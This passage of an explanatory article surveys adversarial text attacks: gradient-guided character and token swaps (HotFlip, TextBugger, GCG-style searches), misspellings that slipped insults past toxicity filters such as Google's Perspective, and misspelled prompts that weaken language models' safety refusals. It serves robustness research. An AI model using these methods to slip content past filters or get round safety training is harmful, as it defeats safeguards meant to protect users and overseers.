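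With a beam of b texts and up to r changes, the search needs on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. For the 200-character text above, a beam of 10 and a limit of 20 changes would require about 200 of each. Measuring the true loss of every candidate at every step would instead take about 2.76 million forward passes (200 × 13,800).

Gil and colleagues compared search methods on a toxicity classifier they had trained on comments from Wikipedia discussions. They counted how many letters each method had to change before the classifier stopped labelling a toxic comment as toxic. About 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities and needed many changes, so they also reported the average number of changes without them.

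| Method | Average letters changed, all comments | Average without repeated profanities |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 56.0 | 24.57 |
| HotFlip, beam of 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 |
| HotFlip+ (beam of 3, with true losses) | 3.2 | 1.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the gradient itself. For ordinary toxic comments, even a greedy search guided by the gradient needed about a tenth as many changes as random choice, and widening the beam hardly helped. Checking true losses, as HotFlip+ does, helped more but took about four times as long per letter as HotFlip with a beam of ten.

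### What HotFlip achieved

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. The model was a 2016 design that built a vector for each word from its characters and passed the vectors to an LSTM. HotFlip could change up to 10% of a story's characters, but it could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, because that is more likely to change the meaning.

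HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the centenary of the South African township of Soweto. This changed the classifier's label from World, with 57% confidence, to Science and Technology, with 95%. Changing "opposition" to "oBposition" in a story about British politics changed the label from World to Business.

These single-letter examples are among the more striking. On average, HotFlip changed 4.18% of the characters, or about eight letters in a 200-character story, to make the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 50% confidence. With beam search, it succeeded on more than 90% of stories even when the classifier had to be at least 90% confident in the wrong topic. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence, and so did an attacker who tried random letters without access to the gradient. About 80% of the chosen changes were substitutions, and deletions outnumbered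 insertions by two to one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues showed crowd workers 600 stories, half of them altered, to test whether people could still tell what the stories were about. The classifier had labelled all the originals correctly and all the altered versions wrongly. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered stories and 85.71% on the altered ones. The altered stories are therefore mostly true adversarial examples for a topic classifier, since people could still usually identify their topics. The test did not measure whether the workers noticed the errors, although some, such as a capital P in the middle of a sentence, are easy to notice.

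How much the gradient improves on random errors depends on the attacker's aim. In the 2018 translation experiments, changing letters at random in every word did nearly as much damage as choosing the changes by gradient. For French, gradient-chosen substitutions reduced the BLEU score to 4.27 and random ones to 6.98. For German, swapping neighbouring letters at random did slightly more damage than choosing the pairs by gradient (4.74 against 4.94). The gradient was much more useful for a precise goal, such as removing one particular word from the English translation of a French sentence. For that task, the gradient attack changed 1.9 characters on average and queried the model about 2,300 times, while the random attack changed 7.7 characters and needed about 8,900 queries. The running times were similar because the gradient attack also had to compute backward passes and sort the results.

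HotFlip did far worse with whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried it on a word-level sentiment classifier for film reviews, with rules meant to preserve the meaning. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, the cosine similarity between their embeddings had to be above 0.8, and HotFlip could not replace common function words such as "the". Under these rules, it produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. One review complained that "enigma" was a good name for such an obscure film. Changing "good" to "terrific" misled the classifier, although the review remained hostile.

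### Choosing the word, then testing ordinary typos

HotFlip's letters can look arbitrary because it considers only their effect on the loss. TextBugger, the attack from Li and colleagues, uses the gradient for less. In its white-box version, the gradient ranks the words by how strongly each affects the model's confidence in the correct label. TextBugger then takes the words in that order and tries five kinds of alteration on each:

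| Alteration | Example for "foolish" |
|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish |
| Delete an inner letter | folish |
| Exchange two neighbouring inner letters | fooilsh |
| Replace a letter with a lookalike or a neighbour on the keyboard | fo0lish |
| Replace the word with one that has a similar embedding | silly |

TextBugger runs the model on all five versions and keeps the one that reduces the confidence most. It then moves on to the next word, stopping when the label changes or when the altered text is no longer similar enough to the original. Testing every version is practical because there are so few of them. It takes about five forward passes for each changed word, plus the gradient computation. TextBugger doesn't use a first-order estimate to choose the typo, so errors like those in the "flim" calculation can affect only the order in which it tries the words.

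TextBugger can also attack models that read whole words. These models don't take individual letters as numerical inputs, so they have no letter gradients for HotFlip to use. But they do have a gradient for each word, which TextBugger can use to choose a word before trying misspellings of it and checking how the model's output changes.

TextBugger's success rate on film reviews ranged from 80.2% for an LSTM on short Rotten Tomatoes reviews, where it altered 10.2% of the words, to 95.2% for logistic regression on long IMDB reviews, where it altered 4.9%. Six alterations to one negative review, including "aw ful", "clichs" and "fo0lish", changed its classification from 99.8% negative to 81.0% positive. On toxic comments from Wikipedia, the success rates were 92.3% for logistic regression, 82.5% for a convolutional network and 94.8% for an LSTM. TextBugger altered about a tenth of the words in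 these comments, or roughly six in a comment of average length. On the same task, FGSM with nearest-neighbour search succeeded only 26% to 34% of the time.

These figures don't show how much of TextBugger's success is due to the gradient, because the only baseline without a gradient made random changes and also skipped the step of testing each typo. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) made a more direct comparison, although they replaced words with synonyms instead of misspelling them. They ranked the words by the size of the gradient, by how much deleting each word changed the model's output, or at random. The results below are for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with synonyms from HowNet, a dictionary-like database. SNLI is a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

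| Texts | Ranked by gradient | Ranked by deletion | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 77.6% success, 189 queries | 91.9%, 364 queries | 72.3%, 279 queries |
| Film reviews | 56.6%, 46 queries | 53.6%, 59 queries | 48.8%, 49 queries |
| SNLI | 68.4%, 25 queries | 84.8%, 47 queries | 82.6%, 30 queries |

Gradient ranking used the fewest queries but was often less successful than deletion, and on SNLI it was less successful than random order. The gaps were much smaller with two other sources of synonyms. The results were probably weak because the size of a gradient measures how steep the loss is around a word, but not whether any permitted synonym lies in the steep direction. HotFlip's g(b) − g(a) does account for the replacement. Random order does well partly because the attack eventually tries every word it needs to.

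### Choosing synonyms with the gradient

*Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applies HotFlip's kind of score to synonyms. For each word in the text, the method lists the words whose embeddings lie within a fixed distance. Other researchers had adjusted these embeddings to move words with opposite meanings apart. The method multiplies the difference between each candidate and the original word by the gradient, then makes the replacement with the best score in the whole text. It repeats this until the label changes, replacing at most a quarter of the words.

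On 200 news stories, this reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 87.5% to 37.5%. Wang and colleagues also tested the sign-matching method of Papernot and colleagues, restricted to the same synonyms, and it reduced the accuracy only to 72.0%. Both methods use the gradient and choose from the same words, so the gap is good evidence that discarding the sizes of the gradient's components weakens the attack when the attacker can make only a few large changes.

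An attack that searched by trial and error reduced the accuracy further, to 30.0%, but took 965 seconds for the 200 stories instead of 8. The results look much stronger than HotFlip's 2% with whole words, mainly because the limits were looser. HotFlip's figure covers only one or two replacements per review.

### From letters to tokens

The character-level and word-level classifiers above are all older than current language models, which read tokens. Most tokens are longer than a letter, so these models have no input number for "the second letter is l". A misspelling may also make the tokeniser split a word differently, so that one token becomes three instead of being swapped for another at the same position. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues therefore describe HotFlip's way of choosing characters as valid only for character-level models in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for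 Language Models* (2024).

Their own attack, Charmer, uses no gradients. It puts a space at each position to find where the model is most sensitive, then tries every character at the most sensitive positions and keeps the one that produces the highest loss. Against a BERT model that classified news stories, it succeeded 98.51% of the time with an average of 3.68 character edits. TextBugger succeeded 50.85% of the time against the same model, well below its results on the older models, although those models were also doing a different task.

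A token model's gradient can still help to choose a misspelling if the attacker lists the misspellings first. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) does this to train models that resist typos. The method lists every version of a sentence with one altered character, computes each version's embedding, and selects the version whose change in embedding has the largest product with the gradient. It also uses the same gradient to take an ordinary FGSM step on the embeddings of other sentences in the batch. The paper reports that many one-character edits move the embedding further than the small steps FGSM training allows for, so the first-order estimate is probably rough here too.

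HotFlip's formula also works for replacing whole tokens, with the vocabulary in place of the alphabet. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses it to shortlist the 50 tokens with the largest estimated rise in loss at each selected position, then runs the model to measure their actual effects. The replacement can be any token in the vocabulary, so the text may become unreadable.

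## Why do readable misspellings confuse content filters?

People can usually read a misspelled word because they can infer the intended word from the remaining letters, the sound and the rest of the sentence. A content filter converts the word into numbers, and one wrong letter can change those numbers completely. Depending on the type of model, the filter may lose the word, split it into unfamiliar fragments, or represent it much like a different word.

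### How people read misspelled words

In September 2003, a paragraph of scrambled text spread across the internet. It claimed that, according to research at Cambridge University, the order of a word's letters doesn't matter as long as the first and last letters are in place. Matt Davis, who worked at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of no such research there. The idea seems to come from Graham Rawlinson's 1976 thesis at the University of Nottingham. Rawlinson later recalled that one fast reader noticed only four or five errors in a page of muddled text.

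The claim is false as a general rule. Davis gave a counterexample that keeps every first and last letter: "A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet". ("Magltheuansr" is "manslaughter".) The viral paragraph is much easier to read. In one of its sentences, eight of the 15 words are intact, mostly short grammatical words such as "the" and "and", which help the reader guess what comes next. Most of the other words only have neighbouring letters swapped, as in "porbelm". In *Sramcbled wrods*, Stollznow (2026) also explains our ability to read scrambled words by context, pattern recognition and prediction, and adds that people miss typos in their own writing because they see what they expect to see.

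Even mild scrambling slows people down. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) asked 30 students to read 80 sentences in which about 40% of the words had swapped letters.

| Letters swapped | Example | Reading speed (words per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 |
| At the end | problme | 189 |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 |

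The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half of them reported that there were a few words they hadn't understood.

Readers cope better with misplaced letters than with wrong ones. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which replacing some of the letters inside words doubled reading time when the new letters looked similar ("pncblem") and tripled it when they looked different ("prkylem"). Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, tracked the eyes of 100 skilled readers and found that a glimpse of "mnokey" just before the eyes reached "monkey" disrupted reading less than a glimpse of "mrekey". Extra letters can be hard to spot if the word already contains them. Grainger (2024), in *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading*, describes an experiment in which people found it harder to reject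 "silecnce" as a non-word than "silernce".

Pelli and Tillman (2007), in *Parts, Wholes, and Context in Reading*, measured how much letters, word shape and context each contribute to reading speed. Their 11 volunteers read ordinary text at an average of 401 words per minute. The average fell to 135 when similar-looking letters replaced the originals, to 291 when the words were shuffled, and to 339 when capitals alternated with small letters, which destroys word shape. From these changes and combinations of them, Pelli and Tillman estimated that letters account for 62% of reading speed, context for 22% and word shape for 16%.

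Word shape may matter even less for jumbled words. Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020), in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, built a model of visual similarity from the appearance of single letters, with no separate component for word shape. The model predicted well how hard it was for people to find one string among copies of another. For example, FOGRET is hard to find among copies of FORGET, while OFRGET is easy.

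Sound also helps people read misspellings. *The Changing Role of Phonology in Reading Development* recounts an experiment by Van Orden in which people often accepted "rows" as a kind of flower because it sounds like "rose". *The role of phonology in lexical access in teenagers* describes studies in which children reading sentences got through "cherch", which sounds like "church", faster than "charch", although both misspellings change only one vowel.

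Context resolves most of the remaining ambiguity. If the order of the inner letters didn't count, readers couldn't tell "form" from "from" by spelling alone. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, found that only about one distinct word in 800 in a large collection of British English had the same outer letters and the same set of inner letters as another. When they blanked out these words in 2.55 million sentences and had BERT choose between the candidates, it picked the right word 96.6% of the time. The rest of each sentence was correctly spelled, however, so context would probably help less in a text full of errors.

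### What a filter receives

Most readers will understand "the loral council" as "the local council", but a filter's input depends on how its model represents words.

A word-level model's vocabulary has a single entry, usually called "unknown", for all unlisted words. If "loral" isn't listed, the model receives "the loral council" as "the [unknown] council". It would receive the same input if the middle word were a rare surname or a misspelled insult. A reader can recognize the insult in "you're an idiiot" from the context and the remaining letters, but a word-level filter receives only "you're an [unknown]", which could also end in a harmless word. Occasionally a misspelling produces another listed word, as when "ships" becomes "hips", and the model then receives the wrong word instead of "[unknown]".

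A subword model breaks unfamiliar words into smaller tokens. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging characters that often occur together. A common word such as "local" therefore tends to get its own token, while "loral" might become "l" and "oral". Instead of the embedding for "local", the model then uses one for the letter "l" and one for "oral", which it learned from text about subjects such as exams and dentistry. Its later layers may still recover the intended word by combining these fragments with the context, particularly if the training text contained similar errors.

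A character-level model computes an embedding from the letters, so every possible string gets its own. This sounds safer, because "loral" shares four of its five letters with "local". But the computed embedding may be closer to that of another word. Ebrahimi and colleagues took words that HotFlip had altered and listed the words whose embeddings were most similar to the result:

| Original word | Altered word | Most similar words |
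|---|---|---|
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress, acts |

"Actr" ended up among related words, which might do little harm, but "loral" ended up near words about ethics instead of geography. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose examples in which the original word was not among the five words most similar to the misspelling, so the table doesn't show how often such shifts happen. They attribute the problem to crowding. A word-level model has to fit only its listed words into the embedding space, whereas a character-level model has to fit every string, which leaves less room for error around each word.

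An attacker using FGSM controls how far an embedding moves, but a writer who misspells a word doesn't, because the model calculates the new embedding from the altered letters. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) describes the resulting shifts as large and unpredictable.

### Which models are easiest to mislead

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that a word-level model withstood misspellings best, even though such models discard a misspelled word completely. They attacked four models that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. One was BERT, which reads subwords. The other three were LSTMs, one given words, one characters and one both. The attacker could insert, delete or replace one inner letter, or swap two, and tried every permitted edit until the label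 changed. For two edits, the search was greedy. The table gives each model's accuracy.

| Model's input | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

With one edit per review, the word-level model lost about a quarter of its correct answers, and BERT and the character-level model each lost about half. The reviews remained easy to understand. In a check of 50 altered reviews that had misled a model, 48 still expressed the original sentiment.

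Pruthi and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of distinct inputs an attacker can produce. There are about 200 ways to insert one letter inside "beautiful". A word-level model maps nearly all of them to the same unknown-word entry, so the attacker can remove the word but do little else. A character-level model computes a different embedding for each string, and a subword model receives many different sequences of fragments, so the attacker has many inputs to try and needs only one that produces the wrong label.

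The results for separate types of edit support this explanation. Swapping two neighbouring letters allows only a handful of variants per word, while inserting a letter allows many. If the number of distinct inputs matters, insertions should do much more damage than swaps to BERT and the character-level model, but only slightly more to the word-level model. As expected, BERT's accuracy was much lower with one insertion (46.2%) than with one swap (64.1%), as was the character-level model's (33.8% compared with 53.6%), while the word-level model's was only slightly lower (60.0% compared with 64.3%).

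The order can reverse when the attacker doesn't search. Kurita and colleagues compiled a list of words associated with toxic comments and altered them at random, without consulting the classifier. They also repeated some of each comment's harmless words at the end to dilute the insults. On comments from Wikipedia discussions, the share of toxic comments caught fell from 82% to 34% for a simple word-based classifier and from 91% to 60% for BERT. The gap was smaller on tweets, where the word-based classifier fell from 62% to 25% and BERT from 72% to 34%.

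The repeated words make it hard to say how much of the damage came from misspellings, but the two experiments are consistent. A random misspelling of an insult usually hides it from a word-level model, while a subword model has some chance of recognizing it from the fragments. An attacker who can test many misspellings can look for the ones the subword model fails to recognize.

Kurita and colleagues also checked whether their changes had made the comments less offensive. Ten people rated 200 comments, half of them toxic, and nobody saw both the original and altered versions of the same comment. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how toxic the two versions seemed.

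### Google's Perspective in 2017

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, showed that the problem affected a real service. Google and its sister company Jigsaw had recently launched Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity, and had put a public demonstration online. On 24 February 2017, Hosseini and colleagues took nine toxic phrases from the demonstration website, misspelled the insulting words and recorded the new scores. They also tried leaving the spelling alone and adding "not". Three of the phrases show the pattern:

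| Insult in the original phrase | Original score | Score when misspelled | Score when negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you're an idiot" | 84% | 20% ("idiiot") | 73% |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% ("stuipd") | 83% |
| "is a moron" | 80% | 13% ("mo.ron") | 65% |

Doubling one letter lowered the first phrase's score by 64 points, although the insult was still clear. Adding "not" reversed the phrase's meaning but lowered the score by only 11 points. Across all nine phrases, the misspelled versions scored between 2% and 20%, and the negated versions scored between 65% and 84%.

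Perspective's scores seem to have depended mainly on whether the phrase contained a recognisable insult, which would explain both kinds of mistake. Misspelling the insult removed most of the evidence the system was using, even though the rest of the sentence was still hostile, while negating the insult left that evidence in place. A system that gave more weight to the whole sentence should have done better on both.

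Hosseini and colleagues also noticed that most misspelled and random words received the same score, 34%. The system may have treated unfamiliar words alike, as a word-level model does, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the model. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It covered nine phrases on one day, and they picked the errors by hand and didn't report how many attempts had failed, so it gives no success rate.

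### Why chosen errors differ from random ones

Hosseini and colleagues described Perspective as "somewhat robust" to random changes in the toxic words, but gave no figures. The scores in the table are low because the attacker in their study keeps trying different errors until the score drops.

Suppose one in ten misspellings of an insult gets past a filter. The filter will catch 90% of random typos and look fairly reliable. But someone who can try 20 different misspellings has about an 88% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9²⁰, if the attempts are independent). A filter's accuracy on ordinary typos is therefore a poor measure of how well it will stop a person who is trying to get past it.

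Ordinary typos also tend to miss the words an attacker would target. In a 30-word comment with one insult, a typo in a random word hits the insult one time in 30, while an attacker misspells the insult deliberately. An attacker who has the model's gradients can also use them to choose the letter, which is why HotFlip needed far fewer changes than random editing.

The attacker may not have to repeat the search for every message. Hosseini and colleagues found that a misspelling that lowered one phrase's score was likely to lower the scores of other phrases containing the same word. They pointed out that an attacker could use this to build a dictionary of working misspellings.

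Training data may help explain why classifiers handle deliberate misspellings worse than accidental ones. Kurita and colleagues note that people wrote the comments in their datasets when no toxicity filter was in place, and so had no reason to disguise insults. A classifier trained on such comments will have learned from some common typos and slang, but from few spellings designed to get past a filter.

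### Clean examples in safety training

A similar gap may affect language models that refuse harmful requests. Developers first train these models on huge amounts of text, including many misspellings, and later teach them what to refuse with a much smaller set of examples. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) argue that these examples contain too few misspellings. A misspelling can split an important word into unfamiliar tokens. The model may still understand the request because of its earlier training, but it has never learned to refuse a request in that form.

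To test this, Li, Wu and Liu searched 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets and found no prompts with deliberately broken-up words. They also asked five small open models what broken-up words referred to, and the models identified between 30% and 60% of them. Before safety training, three models showed only a weak tendency to refuse, which suggests that safety training creates most of the behaviour that misspellings disrupt.

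The lack of misspelled examples in the safety training data is a plausible cause, but it is unlikely to be the only one. Companies don't publish the safety data for these models, so the public datasets are only stand-ins, and the search could miss lightly altered prompts. The experiments were in English and mostly used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When the models lost their initial tendency to refuse, about half of the resulting replies contained nothing harmful. When Li, Wu and Liu added altered prompts to the safety training, the largest improvements came with many more refusals of harmless requests.

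## What can gradients do against a large language model?

An attacker who can feed altered embeddings into a language model can use gradients much as on images. If the attacker can submit only text, gradients indicate roughly which tokens are worth trying, and the attacker has to run the model many times to find the ones that work. Such searches have succeeded against large language models since 2023, but the text they produce is usually meaningless, so their success is not evidence that readable misspellings work.

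### The loss on a whole reply

A classifier's loss depends on one probability, the one it gives to the correct label. A large language model generates a reply one token at a time, so an attacker who wants a particular reply needs a loss that covers all of its tokens. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, searched for prompts that make a chosen output likely. For a prompt x and a target reply with tokens o₁ to oₙ, this amounts to minimising

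L(x, o) = −log p(o₁ | x) − log p(o₂ | x, o₁) − … − log p(oₙ | x, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁)

If the target has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30 = 4.6, which corresponds to a 1% chance of the whole reply. The program gives the model the target's earlier tokens, so one forward pass produces all the terms, and one backward pass produces the gradient for every position in the prompt.

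Lowering the loss doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the target reply. If the model always picks the most probable next token, it is certain to produce the target only when the target's total probability exceeds 0.5, because each of its tokens is then more likely than all the alternatives combined. Jones and colleagues found that the model often produced the target at much lower probabilities.

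The attacker also has far more options at each position. HotFlip chose from an alphabet of letters, whereas GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, about 32,000, according to *Backward Lens* (2024). A 20-token prompt for GPT-2 therefore has about a million possible single-token swaps, and changing two given tokens allows 2.5 billion combinations. Reward models score replies for quality, and *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes an exhaustive search for the single-token replies they rate highest and lowest. An exhaustive search was impossible for longer replies, so the search had to rely on gradients.

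HotFlip's swap formula still applies, but its linear estimate now has to predict the effect of a jump between two embeddings that may be far apart.

### How accurate is the ranking?

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) compared the gradient's ranking with the actual effects of token swaps in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. To understand the model rather than attack it, they looked for text that strongly activates a chosen feature, a direction in the model's internal activations that tends to respond to one kind of content. For 50 features, they drew candidate swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, then measured which ones increased the activation.

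Swapping in a token near the bottom of those 1,024 ranks was about as likely to help as swapping in one near the top, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, highly ranked tokens helped more often. The gradient therefore seems useful for discarding most of the vocabulary, and it sometimes finds an excellent token, but it is poor at ordering the plausible ones. It also ranked some useful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting.

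*How Perturbations Propagate* reports how much an attacker gains by testing the candidates. The experiment replaced up to 30% of the tokens in a passage and measured how badly GPT-2 then predicted the text.

| Replacement tokens | Average loss per token |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Random tokens | 8.52 |
| The gradient's first choice | 8.91 |
| The best of the gradient's top 50, after testing | 11.03 |
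| The best of the gradient's top 100, after testing | 11.65 |

The gradient's first choice raised the loss only slightly more than a random token did. This comparison may slightly understate the gradient's effect, because the program kept the original token whenever the first choice failed to raise the loss. Even so, most of the attack's strength came from testing swaps. A model that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8, and the tested swaps pushed GPT-2's loss above that. Part of that loss probably comes from the inserted tokens, which are hard to predict.

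Tested swaps also led to a higher loss than random ones in the other five models: three larger versions of GPT-2 and two newer Qwen2.5 models. On the larger Qwen model, the loss was 9.80 with tested swaps and 8.61 with random ones. All of these models are small by current standards. Outside researchers can't repeat the measurement on most leading commercial models because their weights are not public.

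### Shifting the embeddings

Someone who runs the model can skip the tokens and pass altered embeddings to its first layer. *EmbedGrad* (2025) uses this to improve ordinary prompts. It can, for example, blend "analyze" with some of the meaning of "evaluate", which is a smaller change than replacing "analyze" with any other word.

One FGSM step may be enough to make a classifier choose a wrong label, but a particular reply is harder to produce because every token in it has to become likely. A single step long enough to produce the reply will often go past the region where the gradient is accurate, so attackers take many small steps, as in PGD. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) used repeated sign steps in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. The resulting vectors don't match any word, require full access to the model and can't be carried over directly to another model.

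An attack can lose its effect completely when the attacker replaces optimised embeddings with real tokens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimised an embedding placed in front of maths problems to change how a model continued its reasoning. The embedding worked as intended until they replaced it with the nearest token in the vocabulary, which typically returned the loss to its level before the optimisation. The nearest token was often further away than the embedding could move without losing its effect. Adding noise during the optimisation, or switching back to real tokens at intervals, did not fully solve the problem.

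The nearest token may not even be the best one available. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025), which is about recovering a prompt from a model's internal activations, attributes this to the model's non-linearity, which means that two nearby embeddings can have different effects in later layers. It proposes testing several nearby tokens at each position to find the one that best reproduces the recorded activations. Prompt recovery has a correct answer because somebody typed the original prompt, but an attacker who optimises a new embedding has no guarantee that any real token will have the same effect.

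### Mixing tokens and rounding

A second approach keeps the input closer to real text. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position and uses gradient descent to adjust them. The model receives an average of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If "cat" has a probability of 0.6 at one position and "dog" has 0.4, the input there is 0.6 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "dog". A setting called the temperature controls how close each mixture is to a single token.

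At the end of the optimisation, the attacker still has to choose one token for each position. The loss might be 0.1 for the mixture of "cat" and "dog", 2 for "cat" alone and 3 for "dog" alone. Rounding to "cat" would then undo nearly all of the optimisation's progress. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) limited this error by making the mixtures more concentrated, which narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10. They found that effective prompts made of real tokens were still much harder to find than effective mixtures.

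### Testing a shortlist of swaps

The third approach uses real tokens throughout, so it needs no rounding, although the tokeniser may still divide the text differently when somebody types it. Like HotFlip+, it tests only a shortlist of the swaps that the gradient ranks highest. Testing every token at one position in GPT-2 would take about 50,000 forward passes, about a thousand times as many as testing a shortlist of 50.

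Jones and colleagues compared this approach with mixing. They used each method to search for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with a given target text, such as the name of a US senator, without using any of the target's tokens. Two methods ranked tokens by gradient to make a shortlist. One used a single gradient, taken at the current token. The other, their own, averaged the gradients at several random tokens, because a first-order estimate gets less accurate farther from the token where the gradient is taken.

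| Target | Shortlist, averaged gradients | Shortlist, single gradient | Mixture of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token phrases from toxic online comments | 58% | 29% | 4% |
| Senators' names, any tokens allowed in the prompt | 72% | 58% | 5% or less |
| Senators' names, only lowercase tokens allowed | 55% | 30% | 5% or less |

The first row counts only phrases that at least one run produced, because there may be no prompt that produces some of the others. Both shortlist methods tested their best candidates, and with a fixed target they differed only in how they estimated the loss. The gap between their results is therefore good evidence that a single gradient predicts the loss poorly for distant tokens.

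A shortlist search is greedy, so it can still get stuck in a local optimum. When Cardoso and colleagues ran one repeatedly from the same starting prompts, the final activations typically differed between runs by about 20% of the strongest activation recorded on ordinary text.

### From weak optimisers to working searches

In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* examined why text optimisers mostly failed against chat models trained to avoid harmful output. Either the models were robust, or inputs that could elicit such output existed and the optimisers were too weak to find them.

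To separate these explanations, the researchers built tests that were certain to have a solution. GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if the preceding text is "The first name [", it is likely to close the bracket instead. The researchers used brute force to find short inputs that led GPT-2 to such rare continuations, then tested whether the optimisers could find any input that did the same. The shortlist method from Jones and colleagues passed 11.1% of the tests and the mixture method passed 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they passed 30.6% and 9.5%. An optimiser that fails most tests known to have a solution can't show that a model is robust. Some of the chat models also accepted images, and PGD on the pixels succeeded against those models every time.

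In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reported that a stronger gradient-guided search succeeded where earlier optimisers had largely failed, in attacks on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Success since then has depended on the goal and the type of model. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) gave the search an easy, harmless goal, making small open models answer in German. Akar first produced this behaviour by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the models' internal activations to push them towards German. Akar then searched for real tokens that would produce the same activations when added to the end of a prompt. The resulting strings reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and models.

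The method has worked less well on diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Neyroud and Corley's *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM* describes a January 2026 test on one such model. The attack had limited success, mainly on the version without instruction training, because the loss took a lot of computation to estimate, fluctuated and often did not match the model's actual output.

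### Why an optimised string is not a misspelling

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, took ordinary prompts and searched for other token sequences that would make a model continue in the same way. For a model trained on children's stories, the search replaced "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass" with a sequence that began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom". Every word is spelled correctly, but the sequence means nothing. For models with subword tokens, the search produced mixtures of word fragments, code and punctuation.

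The optimised prompts relied on tokens that are rare in the training data and used them more evenly than natural text does. On a scale where 1 means every token is equally common, the optimised prompts for the story model scored 0.90 and the originals 0.71. Melamed and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on a small part of each model's internal activations, and these distinguished optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy. The models evidently processed the two kinds of prompt differently, even though the continuations were similar.

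A misspelling tests whether a model can recover a word that a person can still read. An optimised string has no intended word to recover, and nobody can type a shifted embedding. A token search can also put any of tens of thousands of tokens at each position, which gives it far more options than a writer whose misspellings must stay readable. A model could therefore be easy to steer with optimised strings and still handle nearly all readable misspellings correctly.

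Whether typos or token swaps disrupt a model more can depend on the measure. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, simulated keyboard typos in 30% of characters raised GPT-2's loss to 7.19, while tested token swaps at the same nominal rate raised it to 11.03. But the typos changed more of the text that GPT-2 went on to generate, with a normalised edit distance of 0.80 compared with 0.64 for the swaps. The rates aren't equivalent, because altering 30% of characters puts at least one error in about 83% of five-letter words.

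A gradient search can produce misspellings if the attacker restricts it. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) describes a search that mixes word fragments, with added loss terms that favour replacements of similar appearance and length. The aim is to change as few characters of each word as possible. Results from a restricted search like this are relevant to readable misspellings, unlike success rates for unrestricted strings.

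## Do misspellings still confuse modern language models?

Modern language models usually understand misspelled text, but typos still make their answers less accurate. In 2026 tests using misspelled questions, the accuracy of leading commercial models fell by roughly 4 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the typos. The tests did not measure whether filters catch misspelled insults.

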